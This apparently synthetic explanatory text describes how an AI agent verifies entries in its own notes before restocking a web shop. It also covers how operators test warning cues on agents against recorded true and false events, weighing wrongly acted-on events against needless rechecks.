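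### Reading the shop's notes before restocking

On Thursday afternoon, the agent opens its notes and is about to add 40 lamps to the web shop's stock. Before doing so, it should find the entries that, if false, would make the update wrong.

| Order | Entry | What to check it against | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "40 units received" | A stockroom scan or count made after the delivery | Leave the web shop's stock alone |
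| 2 | "Restock the web shop on arrival" | The stock figure and recent changes in the web shop | If someone has already added the lamps, don't add them again |
| 3 | "Ordered 40 units on Monday" | The supplier's reply in the execution log | Ask the supplier what it sent |
| None | "If only 30 come, order 10 more" | Nothing, because it doesn't claim that anything happened | Not applicable |

For the first entry, the agent can start with the log because searching it takes almost no effort. If a scan from Thursday shows 40 lamps and nobody could have sold any since, that is enough. If the log has no scan, or the scan is old, someone needs to look in the stockroom. The third check matters only if the count is not 40.

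If two sources disagree, a recent count of the lamps is better evidence than any number of notes or messages about them. The agent should record the disagreement and ask for another count if the difference matters.

A check is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of acting on that error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lamps are missing, refunds and apologies would cost $50, and a count takes $3 of an employee's time. The expected loss is $10, so the count is worthwhile. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be $1 and the count would not be worthwhile. Checking before the agent writes further notes has a benefit beyond those this calculation includes, because it keeps the error out of those notes.

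Sometimes no second source is available, for instance because the stockroom is locked until Friday. The agent can then wait, or choose an action that does little harm if the lamps are missing, such as letting customers reserve a lamp without paying. Passing the decision to an employee helps only if they can find out something the agent can't. Asking the model again doesn't help, because it would be reading the same entry.

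### Testing a new cue

Before adopting a tag, warning or other cue, an operator should test it on recorded events already known to be true or false. The test should count both the false events that the agent acted on and the true events that it needlessly sent for rechecking. The second count is necessary because an instruction to distrust everything would score perfectly on the first by making the agent recheck every event.

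Kwon's results show how the two counts work together. Suppose a record has 1,000 entries that lead to an action, 50 of them false, and agents respond to them at the rates Kwon measured. This illustration is rough because the rates came from access requests.

| Cue and model | False events acted on, out of 50 | True events needlessly rechecked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, any of the five models | 39 | 0 |
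| "Unverified" tag, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 399 |
| "Unverified" tag, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 703 |
| "Unverified" tag, GPT-4o mini | 39 | 133 |
| Instruction to distrust, any of the five models | 0 | 950 |

With Sonnet, the tag prevents about 30 wrong actions but causes 399 needless checks, or about 14 for each error prevented. That could be worthwhile for large payments but not for desk lamps. If half of the entries were false, there would be less than one needless check per error prevented. The test should therefore use about the same share of false events as the real record, or the operator should adjust the counts afterwards.

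The instruction to distrust worked much like a change in guessing bias. To test whether a cue does more, the operator can give the agent the same entries with no cue, with the real cue, and with the cue attached at random. If the random cue works as well as the real one, the agent is responding to the presence of a label rather than the information in it.

The test also needs many different events. When Chen and colleagues looked at three invented facts, the choice of fact seemed to explain only 2% of the variation in one set of results, but with nine facts it explained 69%. Their 45 runs, from five models on nine facts, held about as much information as 12 independent runs. A shop that tests a cue on 50 different past deliveries will usually learn more than one that replays the same delivery 50 times.

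Researchers should also test the cue as it would be used in practice. If the agent will have to decide which entries are unverified, it should do so in the test, because correct labels supplied by a researcher will make the cue look more effective than it is.
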